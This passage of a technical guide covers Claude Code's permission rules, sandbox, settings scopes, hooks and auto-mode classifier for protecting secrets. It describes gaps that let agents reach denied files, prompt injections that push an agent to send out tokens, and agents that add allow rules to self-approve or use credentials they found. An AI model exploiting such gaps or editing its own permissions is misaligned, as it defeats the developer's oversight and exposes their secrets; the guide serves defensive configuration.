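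- **Shell commands that Claude Code recognises.** `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `sed` and `tee` are among them.
- **Redirections.** Claude Code checks the file when a command takes its input from it with `<` or writes to it with `>`.
- **Attachments.** These include files that the user mentions with `@`, images pasted by path, text selected in a connected editor, and files that Claude Code re-reads after they change.

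The rule doesn't cover shell commands that search a whole folder without naming the files in it, or programs that open files themselves. The shop's tests, for example, load `.env` when they start, but Claude Code checks only the command `npm test`. If a failing test prints the database password in its error message, the agent receives it with the rest of the output.

An ask rule protects secrets less well than a deny rule. With `Read(secrets/**)` as an ask rule, Claude Code prompts the user when the agent searches that folder directly, but not when a search of the whole project returns files from `secrets`.

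The coverage grew during 2026, so the same settings file protects more in a later release:

| Version | What deny rules on paths began to cover |
|---|---|
| 2.1.228 | The Write tool, when a Read rule covers the path |
| 2.1.257 | Files that a shell command takes as input with `<` |
| 2.1.268 | The real location of a folder that the rule names through a link |
| 2.1.269 | Files that `tee` writes, under Edit rules |
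| 2.1.290 | Pasted image paths, and denied names in the listing of a folder mentioned with `@` |

Two colleagues with identical settings can therefore have different protection if one of them updates by hand. The table also suggests caution in relying on the rule, because each entry was a gap until Anthropic closed it, and developers couldn't see the gap from the settings file.

#### Rules that never match

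Claude Code accepts some path rules but never applies them. It checks all file changes against Edit rules and all reads against Read rules, so a developer who wants to stop changes to the `secrets` folder needs `Edit(secrets/**)`. The rule `Write(secrets/**)` does nothing, even though the tool that creates files is called Write.

The same applies to paths in rules for NotebookEdit and Glob, according to Anthropic's October documentation, and the November edition adds Grep. A rule that names one of these tools without a path works, but it blocks the tool everywhere. A Read deny rule doesn't stop NotebookEdit from changing notebook files, so blocking those changes also requires an Edit deny rule.

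A `.claudeignore` file has no effect in Claude Code. The name is plausible because git uses `.gitignore` to list files to ignore. *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* (2026) mentions that its author had heard the file suggested but believed Claude Code didn't support it. Anthropic's documentation confirms that it doesn't, and Anthropic tells users to move the entries to Read deny rules.

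### Secrets that leaked despite a rule

jankovd, in *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, describes a leak from a project whose denylist wasn't empty. It had a rule for every folder named `secrets` and two more for `.kamal`, a folder of deployment settings. The agent ran a search, and its output included a line from the file `.kamal/secrets` with a live password.

The first rule didn't match because it covers the contents of folders named `secrets`, and this was a file named `secrets`. The other two rules did cover its folder, so the patterns weren't the problem. According to jankovd, the rules apply only when the agent uses the Read tool. Current versions cover somewhat more, but Anthropic's documentation says they still don't cover shell searches that don't name the file. It refers users to the sandbox if they need to keep every program out.

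The output in the post shows the password as rotated, meaning that jankovd replaced it. This is the right response to any such leak, because deleting the conversation from the developer's machine doesn't remove the copy sent to the model's provider, which jankovd says keeps data for 30 days.

Read rules apply to file paths, so they don't cover secrets held in environment variables. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent in automated GitHub workflows, could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed text from untrusted people. Workflows commonly hold such secrets in environment variables.

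Permission rules can contain secrets. If a user permanently approves a command that includes an access token, Claude Code may save the token in `.claude/settings.local.json` as part of the rule. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that the security firm Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on the public npm registry and found this file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained working credentials. Claude Code tells git to ignore the file, but this evidently doesn't always keep it out of a package, so developers should check a package's contents before publishing it.

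### Adding the sandbox

The University of Vermont points out in guidance for its users that an agent can reach the same files through its file tools or through shell commands. Permission rules cover the file tools, while the sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start.

Turning on the sandbox without writing any other rules does little to protect secrets. By default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files.

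When the sandbox is on, it also enforces the developer's Read deny rules, so the three rules for the shop stop the tests, and any script the agent writes, from opening the files they cover. But the Read tool can still open a path that the developer lists only in the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, so a Read deny rule is the better place to start.

A leading slash in a Read rule refers to the project folder, but sandbox paths work differently. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that a single leading slash in a sandbox path means the root of the filesystem. A developer who copies `/secrets` from a Read rule into `denyRead` would block a folder at the top of the disk and leave the project's `secrets` folder readable by shell commands.

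For environment variables, the sandbox has a separate `credentials` setting, which can also list files:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "credentials": {
      "files": [
        { "path": "~/.aws/credentials", "mode": "deny" }
      ],
      "envVars": [
        { "name": "GITHUB_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code then removes `GITHUB_TOKEN` from the environment before each sandboxed command and blocks reads of the AWS credentials file. Arrange Act Assert recommends also listing at least `~/.ssh` and the credentials for Google Cloud and npm.

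The setting protects only what the developer thinks to list. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* instead closes the whole home directory to shell commands and lists exceptions, such as the project and the caches of a few development tools. If makandra's developers forget an entry, a tool fails and they notice. Claude Code's `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting makes the file tools refuse anything outside the session's folders, even in bypassPermissions mode, and applies much of the same limit to sandboxed commands. It would protect the key in `~/.ssh`, but the two `.env` files and the `secrets` folder are inside the project and still need rules.

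#### When the project needs the secret

Blocking every program from reading a secret also blocks the programs that need it. In the sandbox, the shop's tests can't load `.env`, and on Linux, git can't use the key in `~/.ssh` to push over SSH. A developer who pushes by hand may welcome the restriction on git. Losing the tests is a bigger problem because the agent can't check its own work without them.

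Anthropic offers masking for some secrets. With `"mode": "mask"`, a sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real token. When the command sends a web request to an approved host, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token. The request works, but the command and its output never contain the real token.

Masking needs more setup than blocking because the proxy has to decrypt the request to change it. It works for web service tokens but not for most database passwords, since database programs usually bypass the proxy and can't connect from the sandbox. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but blocks a masked file completely. If the developer masks only part of a file and the pattern for the secret matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default, so Anthropic advises the stricter `deny` option when the file might still contain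 the secret.

Another way to keep the agent out of secret files is to run the agent under its own user account. McCanna, in *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, restricts `.env` to the developer's account and starts Claude Code as another user, so the operating system refuses reads from both file tools and shell commands. *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* discusses a similar arrangement and raises the concern that the application would then lack permission to read its own settings during tests. A separate account would also complicate ownership of files that the agent and developer both edit.

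| Control | File tools | Programs that open the file themselves | Effect on the project's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Discourages reading | Discourages reading | None |
| Read deny rule | Blocks | Doesn't block | None |
| Sandbox `denyRead` only | Doesn't block | Blocks | They can't load the secret |
| Read deny rule with the sandbox on | Blocks | Blocks | They can't load the secret |
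| Separate user account | Blocks | Blocks | They can't load the secret if the agent runs them |

The sandbox rows apply only to commands that run inside the sandbox. Claude Code leaves the sandbox off by default, doesn't support it on native Windows, and may let a command that fails in the sandbox run again outside it.

### Keeping real secrets out of the project

The developer can give the shop's tests a local database with invented customers and put its password in `.env`, while the real passwords stay on the production server or in a password manager on another account. The agent can then run the tests without a rule for `.env`, and a test that prints the password does no harm, because the password protects only invented data. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can't by default connect directly to a server that runs outside the sandbox on the same machine. If the sandbox is on,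 a developer using macOS can change a setting to permit the connection. On Linux, the test command has to start the database itself or run outside the sandbox.

Moving the real `.env` to another folder on the same machine helps much less, because shell commands can read most of the disk by default. For high-security deployments, Anthropic describes using a boundary between components with different levels of trust to protect things such as credentials.

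Even careful path rules can miss a secret. PocketOS's agent took the access token from an unrelated file, and a rule for `.env` or `secrets` would have helped only if the token had been there. Before running an agent, a developer can search the project for forgotten tokens and revoke each one or replace it with one that has narrower permissions.

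## Combining organisation, project and personal settings

A developer can put the rules that protect the shop's secrets in project or personal settings, and an employer may add its own rules. Claude Code reads all of these settings and must resolve any conflicts between them.

### Four files

A settings scope is the level at which someone sets a rule. Anthropic describes four, each with its own file:

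| Scope | File | Who writes it | In version control? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | `managed-settings.json`, in a system folder | An administrator | No, the company installs it | Every project on the machines that receive it |
| Project | `.claude/settings.json` | The team | Yes, once somebody commits it | This project, for everyone who clones it |
| Local (one person's copy of a project) | `.claude/settings.local.json` | The developer, and Claude Code when it saves an approval | No | This project, on this developer's machine |
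| User (one person everywhere) | `~/.claude/settings.json` | The developer | No | Every project on this developer's machine |

An organisation can also deliver its settings through device-management software or from Anthropic's web console.

Installing Claude Code does not create any of these settings files. Claude Code creates the local file when it first saves an approval, and configures git to ignore it. A developer who creates the file by hand has to add it to `.gitignore`. The `/permissions` dialog lists every rule with the file it comes from, so it is the quickest place to look when a rule behaves unexpectedly.

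Cloud sessions run on another machine with a fresh clone of the repository, so they don't have the developer's user and local settings files or an organisation file installed on the laptop. For example, a rule against `git push` in the user file doesn't apply in the cloud. A session with a single repository usually reads the committed project file, and most cloud sessions also receive organisation settings from the web console.

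### Rules add up, other settings replace each other

For an ordinary setting, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets it. From highest to lowest, the levels are organisation settings, command-line options, the local file, the project file and the user file. If the team's project file selects one model and a developer's local file selects another, the developer gets the model from the local file and colleagues keep the one from the project file.

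Claude Code combines the permission rules from all the settings files, so each file can add rules but can't remove another file's. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. A deny rule at any level therefore overrides an allow rule at any other, even when the user's file denies something the organisation allows.

Suppose a developer at a company works on the shop with these rules:

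| File | Allow | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | None | None | `Bash(terraform destroy *)` |
| Project | `Bash(npm test *)`, `Bash(git push *)` | `Bash(npx prisma migrate *)` | None |
| Local | `Bash(npx prisma migrate *)` | None | None |
| User | `Bash(gh pr view *)`, `Bash(terraform *)` | None | `Bash(git push *)` |

In Manual mode, once the developer has trusted the folder, five tool calls would have these outcomes:

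| Tool call | Outcome | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | The project's allow rule |
| `gh pr view 412` | Runs | The user file's allow rule, which the project's allowlist doesn't replace |
| `npx prisma migrate dev` | Prompts | The project's ask rule, despite the local allow rule |
| `git push origin login-fix` | Refused | The user file's deny rule, despite the project's allow rule |
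| `terraform destroy` | Refused | The organisation's deny rule, despite the user file's allow rule |

The team lets the agent upload code, but this developer prefers to do it by hand, and a deny rule in the lowest-ranking file is enough to stop the agent. If the lists replaced each other like ordinary settings, only the organisation's denylist would remain, and the developer's rule against uploads would be lost.

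The migration prompts are the most likely to annoy the developer. A local allow rule can't loosen a shared ask rule, so choosing "don't ask again" for a migration saves a rule that has no effect. Anthropic writes that each teammate can override the project file in a local file, but that applies to ordinary settings, not to ask rules. To stop the prompts, the team has to change the project file.

The command-line option `--allowedTools` adds allow rules for one session and `--disallowedTools` adds deny rules, but neither can undo a deny rule from a settings file.

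Although the starting permission mode sits in the same `permissions` block as the rules, it is an ordinary setting, so a project's choice of mode normally replaces the developer's own. However, Claude Code ignores the two most permissive values, `auto` and `bypassPermissions`, in project and local files.

According to Anthropic, if the project file sets the mode to `auto`, Claude Code ignores that value but also skips the mode in the user file. It uses the built-in default instead, which is auto mode for interactive terminal sessions. A developer who has chosen Manual mode for all projects should therefore check the status bar in a new project, or start the session with `--permission-mode default`.

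Anthropic warns that a mod, an add-on whose code can answer permission checks, can also approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, the deny rule still holds if the machine has organisation settings or the developer has signed in to a Team or Enterprise account. A developer with a personal account should find out how a mod handles permission checks before installing it.

### Workspace trust

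Anyone who can commit to a repository can edit its project settings file. If its allow rules took effect as soon as someone opened the folder, the author of a public repository could approve commands on the machine of anyone who cloned and opened it.

Claude Code therefore doesn't apply the file's allow rules until the developer accepts a trust dialog, which lists those rules and any extra folders the file would open to the agent. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent. A malicious deny rule could get in the developer's way but couldn't run anything. CraftedSignal lists a flaw, fixed in version 2.1.53, that let a repository's settings file bypass the dialog.

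A colleague who hasn't accepted the trust dialog still sees prompts for commands that the team has allowed. Accepting it trusts the whole git repository except for other repositories nested inside it, such as submodules. If a developer starts Claude Code in the home directory, trust lasts only for that session, which avoids trusting every folder underneath.

The dialog is a one-time check, but Claude Code reloads settings files whenever they change, so an allow rule that arrives later with a `git pull` probably takes effect without a new dialog. Teams should review changes to `.claude/settings.json` as carefully as changes to the code.

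The allow rules in the local file normally apply without the developer having to trust the folder, since the developer wrote them. But a repository's author could commit a file with the same name. If git tracks the file, Claude Code treats it as part of the repository and doesn't apply its allow rules until the developer trusts the folder.

Claude Code has to run git to check whether git tracks the local settings file, but running git in an unfamiliar folder could start that folder's own scripts. It therefore doesn't run git until the developer has trusted the folder or a parent whose trust extends to it. Until then, it doesn't apply the local file's allow rules in almost any folder, even if the developer wrote them.

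### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

The command `claude -p` carries out one task without a conversation, often on a server that tests each change to a project. No trust dialog appears, so Claude Code skips the project's allow rules unless somebody has already trusted that repository on that machine. Trusting a parent folder isn't enough. If the server starts from a clean state every time, nobody will have trusted the repository, so Claude Code will skip those rules.

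These runs start in Manual mode by default, and Claude Code refuses any call that would need approval. The agent may therefore be unable to run `npm test`, even though the team's project file allows it. The person who sets up the run can allow the command directly, as in this example from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

```shell
claude -p "run the test suite" --permission-mode dontAsk \
  --allowedTools "Bash(npm test)" "Read"
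```

The allow rules here come from whoever starts the run, so they don't depend on trust in the repository. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code denies every call that would otherwise trigger a prompt, including calls that match an ask rule. On this server, an ask rule for migrations therefore blocks them.

Other settings in the repository can still take effect when no dialog appears. A project can also define hooks, and Anthropic advises developers to decide what a repository may run on their machine before using `claude -p` in one they didn't write.

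`disableAllHooks` is an ordinary setting, so if a developer turns hooks off in the user file, the project file can turn them back on. To keep them off, the developer can set `disableAllHooks` on the command line, which outranks the project file, or pass `--setting-sources user` to leave out the project's settings altogether. The second option also removes the project's deny rules, so it suits a stranger's repository better than the team's own.

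A typing error can also remove those deny rules. Settings files are strict JSON, so a comma after the last item makes the file invalid. In an interactive session, Claude Code reports the broken file and offers to fix it, but a `claude -p` run skips the file and continues without its rules.

With the narrow allowlist above, the missing deny rules do little damage, because Claude Code refuses unlisted commands anyway. In bypassPermissions mode, those rules may have been the only thing blocking a command. Running `claude doctor` on the server after each settings change reveals the error.

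### Keeping the agent out of its own rules

An agent that can edit its permission files can approve its own commands. Rule changes take effect during a Claude Code session, so an agent that added `Bash(*)` to the user settings file could run its next command without a prompt.

An overeager agent that can't run the tests may treat the missing allow rule as another configuration problem and add the rule itself, without any malicious intent. An agent misled by a web page could make the same edit, and the new rule would remain in later sessions, when the page is no longer in the conversation.

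Claude Code therefore gives special treatment to a set of protected paths, including most of the `.claude` folder. An allow rule for file edits doesn't cover them, because the check for protected paths comes first. The outcome depends on the permission mode:

| Mode | When the agent tries to write to a protected path |
|---|---|
| Manual, acceptEdits | Claude Code prompts |
| Plan | The classifier decides if auto mode is available, otherwise Claude Code prompts |
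| Auto | The classifier decides |
| dontAsk | Claude Code refuses |
| bypassPermissions | The write goes ahead |

Plan mode also lets the write go ahead if the developer started the session with bypassPermissions available.

The prompt can include an option to let Claude edit files in the project's `.claude` folder for the rest of the session. A developer who chooses this option to approve a harmless edit also approves later changes to the project's permission rules, so approving one edit at a time is safer.

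A deny rule gives firmer protection because it also applies in bypassPermissions mode. A developer who starts sessions at the top of the project could add these to the user file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(.claude/settings.json)",
      "Edit(.claude/settings.local.json)",
      "Edit(~/.claude/settings.json)"
    ]
  }
}
```

Saved approvals should still work, because the harness writes them itself. But the agent could no longer update the settings on request, and the skill that builds an allowlist from past sessions would probably fail at its last step. Like other path rules, this one doesn't cover a program that opens the file itself.

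Editing several other protected paths can change what an allowed command does. These are the `.git` folder, the shell's startup files, npm's configuration file and `.husky`, a folder of scripts that git runs at each commit, among others. Anthropic doesn't list `package.json` as a protected path, so the ask rule for editing that file is still useful.

The harness has less to do to protect the organisation's settings file. On Linux the file is in `/etc/claude-code`, where ordinary accounts normally can't write, so the operating system stops an agent running under such an account from changing it. A developer with administrator rights can still change it. Anthropic notes that on WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows, the user can write to this folder.

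### Where each rule belongs

The rule for `npm test` belongs in the project file because the project defines what the command runs and everyone who works on it needs the rule. Deny rules for the project's secrets belong there too, since they take effect as soon as a new colleague starts their first session, before they accept the trust dialog.

The user file suits allow rules for commands that do the same thing in every project, such as `gh pr view`, and deny rules for the developer's own secrets, such as `Read(~/.ssh/**)`. The local file suits rules that are specific to one project on one machine, and rules the developer wants to try before proposing them to the team. Before moving a path rule between files, the developer should check which directory its pattern starts from.

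Deny rules that must always apply belong in the organisation's settings, because anyone who can edit the project file can delete the rules in it, and a single command-line option can make a run ignore that file. Programs that start Claude Code through Anthropic's software development kit load the organisation's settings even if they exclude all the others.

An allow rule in the user file can also apply in projects the developer has no reason to trust. Suppose a developer adds `Bash(npm test *)` there to avoid repeating it in six projects, then later clones an unfamiliar library to investigate a bug. The trust dialog lists only what the library's own settings would permit, which may be nothing. The agent can still run `npm test` without a prompt, and that command runs a script written by someone the developer doesn't know.

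The developer wanted to trust six test scripts but wrote a rule that allowed every test script on the machine. Putting the rule in each project's settings takes a few minutes longer but keeps it from applying to the library.

Saved approvals can also apply more widely than the developer expects within one repository. The shop's repository has two folders, `services/mail` and `services/payments`, each with a script called `reset`. In a session started in `services/mail`, where the script only empties a test mailbox, the developer answers "don't ask again" for `npm run reset`. Claude Code saves the rule at the top of the repository, so in a later session started in `services/payments`, the same command runs without a prompt and clears the payment records.

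Starting in a subfolder makes this worse, because Claude Code looks for the local file at the top of the repository but doesn't look there for the project file. If a session starts in `services/payments`, the saved approval therefore applies, but a deny rule in the top-level project file doesn't load.

On Windows, Claude Code keeps both files in the starting folder, so the approval applies only to the mail service. On macOS and Linux, the developer can start every session at the top of the repository, which loads the shared deny rules. The team can also give the two scripts different names, such as `reset-mail` and `reset-payments`.

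### Letting only the organisation write rules

An organisation's deny rules already override everyone else's allow rules. They don't stop a developer from allowing `Bash(python *)` or some other broad command that no deny rule covers. For that, Claude Code has a switch called `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`:

```json
{
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
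    "deny": ["Read(.env)", "Bash(terraform destroy *)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

With the switch on, Claude Code ignores permission rules from the project, local and user files and from `--allowedTools`. The example also needs its last line, because the switch alone doesn't stop anyone from entering bypassPermissions mode.

This control inconveniences developers. In Manual mode, a team that uses an unusual build tool sees a prompt for every build until an administrator adds a rule. Choosing "don't ask again" doesn't help, because Claude Code ignores the local file. The extra routine prompts also increase approval fatigue.

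The switch also discards rules that made the agent safer, because according to Anthropic it covers ask and deny rules as well as allow rules. In the earlier example, the developer's rule against uploads and the team's ask rule for migrations would both disappear. An administrator should collect the existing deny and ask rules from the company's projects before turning the switch on.

The switch causes a particular problem for Cowork, the desktop agent, because it drops the allow rules that the desktop app uses to give Cowork access to the user's chosen folder. If the session asks before edits, Cowork can't show the prompt, so the user can't approve the write. For most companies, a short organisation denylist that leaves the other settings files in force is a better starting point. The switch makes more sense where an administrator can respond quickly to requests for new rules.

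When an organisation delivers settings in more than one way, Claude Code doesn't merge them by default. It takes nearly everything from the highest-ranked source. The web console ranks first, then device-management software, then files on the machine.

Suppose a company has installed a file that denies `terraform destroy` on every laptop, and somebody later uses the web console to limit which models people can choose. On machines that receive the console's settings, Claude Code stops using the file's deny rule without warning. The `/status` command shows which source is in force and which ones Claude Code skipped. In version 2.1.242 or later, an administrator can combine the sources by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the console.

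Another application that starts Claude Code, such as a code editor, can also supply organisation settings. By default, Claude Code ignores these if an administrator has deployed their own. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes an option to merge the two, so that the application's settings can tighten the administrator's policy but not loosen it. However, Anthropic says the application's allow rules still apply unless the administrator also turns on the organisation-only switch.

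Codex has its own organisation-level file, `requirements.toml`, which PromptArmor covers alongside Claude Code's. Codex applies the strictest decision, so an allow rule in one rule file can't cancel a forbidden rule in another. But it saves approvals per user, so a command approved while working on the shop is also approved in the next repository the developer clones.

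## Prohibitions no pattern can express, and the controls that take them over

A rule in any settings file needs a pattern for the command, path or domain it covers, and many of a team's prohibitions can't be written as patterns. "Never run `npm publish`" translates directly into a deny rule, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" doesn't, because the harness would have to recognise a secret and know that the output is a log. The two sentences look equally binding in `CLAUDE.md`, the instruction file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session.

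### How many written prohibitions have a matching control

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many security instructions in real `CLAUDE.md` files Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control. Yan took 481 public files from GitHub and extracted all 4,661 lines or sentences with a term such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model judged 870 of them to be security-related, meaning that violating them could expose or change data, interrupt a system, harm privacy or skip a required approval.

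The model then compared each instruction with Claude Code's permission rules, permission modes and sandbox settings. To match, a control had to cover the whole instruction, including the condition that makes the action wrong and the person who must approve it, without also blocking many safe actions. Hooks didn't count because they need code or a model's judgement.

The model found a match for 144 of the 870 instructions (16.6%). Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 candidates without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on whether a control matched for 111 of the 115 candidates that both considered security-related. After resolving the disagreements and weighting the sample, Yan estimates that 4.4% of the security instructions have a matching control (95% interval 2.6 to 6.7%). One practitioner used a looser standard, accepting any rule that could target the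 right command or path, which gave 14.3%.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on what counts as a match. The matches that the practitioners rejected were of four kinds:

| Instruction | Why no built-in control matches it |
|---|---|
| Publish the package only when making a release | A pattern can't tell whether this is a release |
| Never commit secrets | Permission rules don't inspect the contents of a commit |
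| The server may read a certain database field but never write to it | A path rule can't single out the field |
| Only calls to the language model may leave the network | A list of domains doesn't describe what the data is for |

The strict standard understates how useful permission rules are. An ask rule for `npm publish` can't identify a release, but it prompts the developer, who can. That works well if releases happen once a month, but the strict standard doesn't count it as a match. The 4.4% is better read as the share of instructions that a control can apply in full. The looser figures, around 15%, are closer to the share for which a developer could write a helpful rule.

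The extraction method also missed instructions. One practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 eligible security instructions, of which the method had captured 63 (66.3%, interval 48.8 to 82.0%). It mostly missed plain statements and rules that used other words. The missed instructions may have matching controls more often than the captured ones, but even if one in five did, the overall share with matching controls would stay below 10% under the strict standard.

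A developer can't tell from the wording which instructions have a control behind them. By the model's count, 23% of instructions with "never" and 7% of those with "must" had a matching control, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because a developer who writes a security rule there doesn't learn whether anything will enforce it. A team may still enforce the same prohibition with a hook or a check on its server, so the study doesn't show that these projects are unprotected.

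### Written rules beside an enforced limit

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to compare the effects of an instruction file and a software-enforced limit when an agent reaches a forbidden action. Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on small projects under three conditions: no instruction file, a 278-word file of rules, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Dhuri turned off the products' permission prompts, so the results don't apply to permission rules.

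All the agents except Gemini CLI, whose prepaid credit ran out, also faced four boundaries:

- A service refused a request, and an older route marked "do not use" would have finished the job.
- The agent's access token didn't work, and a more powerful one lay in a file the task didn't need.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its token elsewhere.
- A project file recommended an invented package for a job that needed none.

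Each boundary had 15 runs per condition. For the three boundaries that involved a service, Dhuri put a gate in front of the service. The gate is an ordinary filter that blocks a fixed list of requests and logs each attempt.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 of them without the file and 2 with the rules. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked them. A forbidden request reached the service in 7 of the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, but the service refused it in 3 of those 7.

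Dhuri admits to an error that prevents the intended comparison. The plan was to run the agents with and without the gate, both under the rules and without any file, but the launch script applied the gate to all these runs at those three boundaries. The agents couldn't cross in either condition, so the study can't show whether the written rules would have stopped them. The runs without a gate used the neutral file, so they differ from the others in two ways. The difference between three attempts and two is also far too small to support a conclusion.

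The file does seem to have influenced behaviour. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used the token it had found. When the file included a rule against using credentials not given for the task, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to stop one attempt. But agents can interpret the same sentence differently. Codex applied a line about repeated requests to parts of the work that the tasks hadn't mentioned, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points with the same file.

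Another study that Dhuri cites, of a system called ContextCov, comes closer to the missing comparison. ContextCov turns the rules in instruction files into checks outside the model. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules when ContextCov enforced them and 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt.

### Hooks, which apply the user's own logic

A pattern describes a command, but a prohibition often depends on something else, such as which database the project is using. A hook can check this: before a tool call runs, Claude Code starts the user's script and passes it the complete call. The script can read files or query git, then block the call, force a prompt or let the call skip its prompt.

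Suppose the developer of the online shop wants migrations to run freely on a local test database but to need approval anywhere else. An allow rule for `npx prisma migrate *` can't make that distinction. The developer can keep the rule and run this hook before each migration:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# Skip the question only for the local test database
if grep -q '^DATABASE_URL=.*@localhost[:/]' .env; then
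  exit 0
fi
cat <<'EOF'
{"hookSpecificOutput": {
  "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
  "permissionDecision": "ask",
  "permissionDecisionReason": "The project isn't using the local test database"
}}
EOF
```

The script checks for the one safe database rather than a list of dangerous ones, so a missing or unfamiliar setting leads to a prompt. The prompt can also give the reason, which isn't clear from the command alone. The hook relies on `.env` being accurate. If a command can name a different database, the script must also check the command.

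Hooks can fail in ways that permission rules don't, because the user writes the code. One of Anthropic's example hooks blocks edits to protected files. It searches for `.env` anywhere in the path, so it also blocks the harmless template `.env.example`. It extracts the path from the call with a separate program, jq. If jq isn't installed, the path comes out empty and the script allows the edit. Developers should therefore trigger every new hook once as a test on each machine that relies on it.

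#### The order of hooks and rules

Claude Code runs hooks before it checks the permission rules, but a hook's approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. In Manual mode, with no mods installed, the usual outcomes are:

| The hook's answer | A deny rule matches | An ask rule matches | Only an allow rule matches | No rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
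| Prompt | Refused | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts |
| Allow | Refused | Prompts | Runs | Runs |
| No answer | Refused | Prompts | Runs | Prompts, unless read-only |

A hook can therefore block some of what a broad allow rule permits, an exception the rule can't make itself, but it can't permit anything a deny rule forbids.

Anthropic suggests allowing every shell command and having a hook reject a few. If the hook only searches for certain text, it is a denylist with the same omissions as deny rules. A hook is most useful when it checks a fact that isn't in the command. It runs before the command, so it can't observe what a program does after it starts.

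Claude Code also offers hooks in which a Claude model makes the decision. They suit conditions that are hard to write as code, but the same call may get different answers at different times.

### A sandbox, which limits effects

The operating system enforces a sandbox without examining the command's text. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the developer has added. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each domain.

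Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox has to limit both files and the network. A misled agent could send out any file it can read if the network is open, and it could escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access is unrestricted.

Turning on the sandbox also changes when Claude Code prompts. In the default auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt even if no allow rule covers them. Deny rules still apply, and so do ask rules with a pattern, such as `Bash(git push *)`. An ask rule for the whole Bash tool has no effect on sandboxed commands, because the sandbox substitutes for that prompt. Commands that can't run inside the sandbox go through the ordinary permission check. A developer who wants both the sandbox's limits and the usual prompts can select regular permissions mode.

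In the invented log of 200 prompts, the 12 prompts for `python` had to stay. Those commands could run without a prompt in the sandbox, because its limits apply to whatever program Python runs.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented, and Anthropic doesn't describe the sample. Its staff may have configured the sandbox well for their own projects, so a team whose tools contact many different hosts could see a smaller reduction.

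The sandbox leaves several gaps:

- **Other tools.** It covers shell commands but not Claude Code's file tools or MCP servers. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient by itself for unattended runs, and suggests adding a container or a virtual machine around it.
- **Failure to start.** If a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` turns this into an error.
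- **The project itself.** As with Cursor's sandbox, a command can still delete the project's files.
- **Allowed domains.** In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company concludes that allowing a domain grants access to every function reachable there. A site that the agent needs for downloads may also accept uploads.

### A classifier, which judges an action in context

Some actions are right or wrong depending on what the user asked for. Deleting a branch on the shared server is fine if the user named that branch, but a serious mistake if the user only said "clean up". Patterns, hooks and sandboxes would normally treat both deletions the same way. In auto mode, a classifier instead compares the action with the conversation.

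Many calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately runs its own read-only tools and any calls the user's allow rules cover, and it accepts most file edits inside the project because the developer can review them in git. The classifier reviews most other calls, including shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the machine.

Any call that an allow rule covers skips the classifier, so auto mode ignores broad rules such as `Bash(python *)` and `Bash(npm run *)`, as well as rules that allow the whole shell. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply.

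#### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes tool output, where a prompt injection would appear. If instructions on a web page cause the agent to try to send the project's passwords to a stranger, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the transfer.

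Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other inputs. When it also read the agent's explanations and the tool output, it did worse at catching overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Even the chosen version has trouble with details the user didn't provide. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

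The agent still reads the web page, so a separate check scans tool output first. If the text looks like a prompt injection, Claude Code adds a warning for the agent.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reconsiders only the flagged calls and reasons about them before deciding.

#### Error rates

Anthropic published these results for a version that ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model:

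| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocks a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
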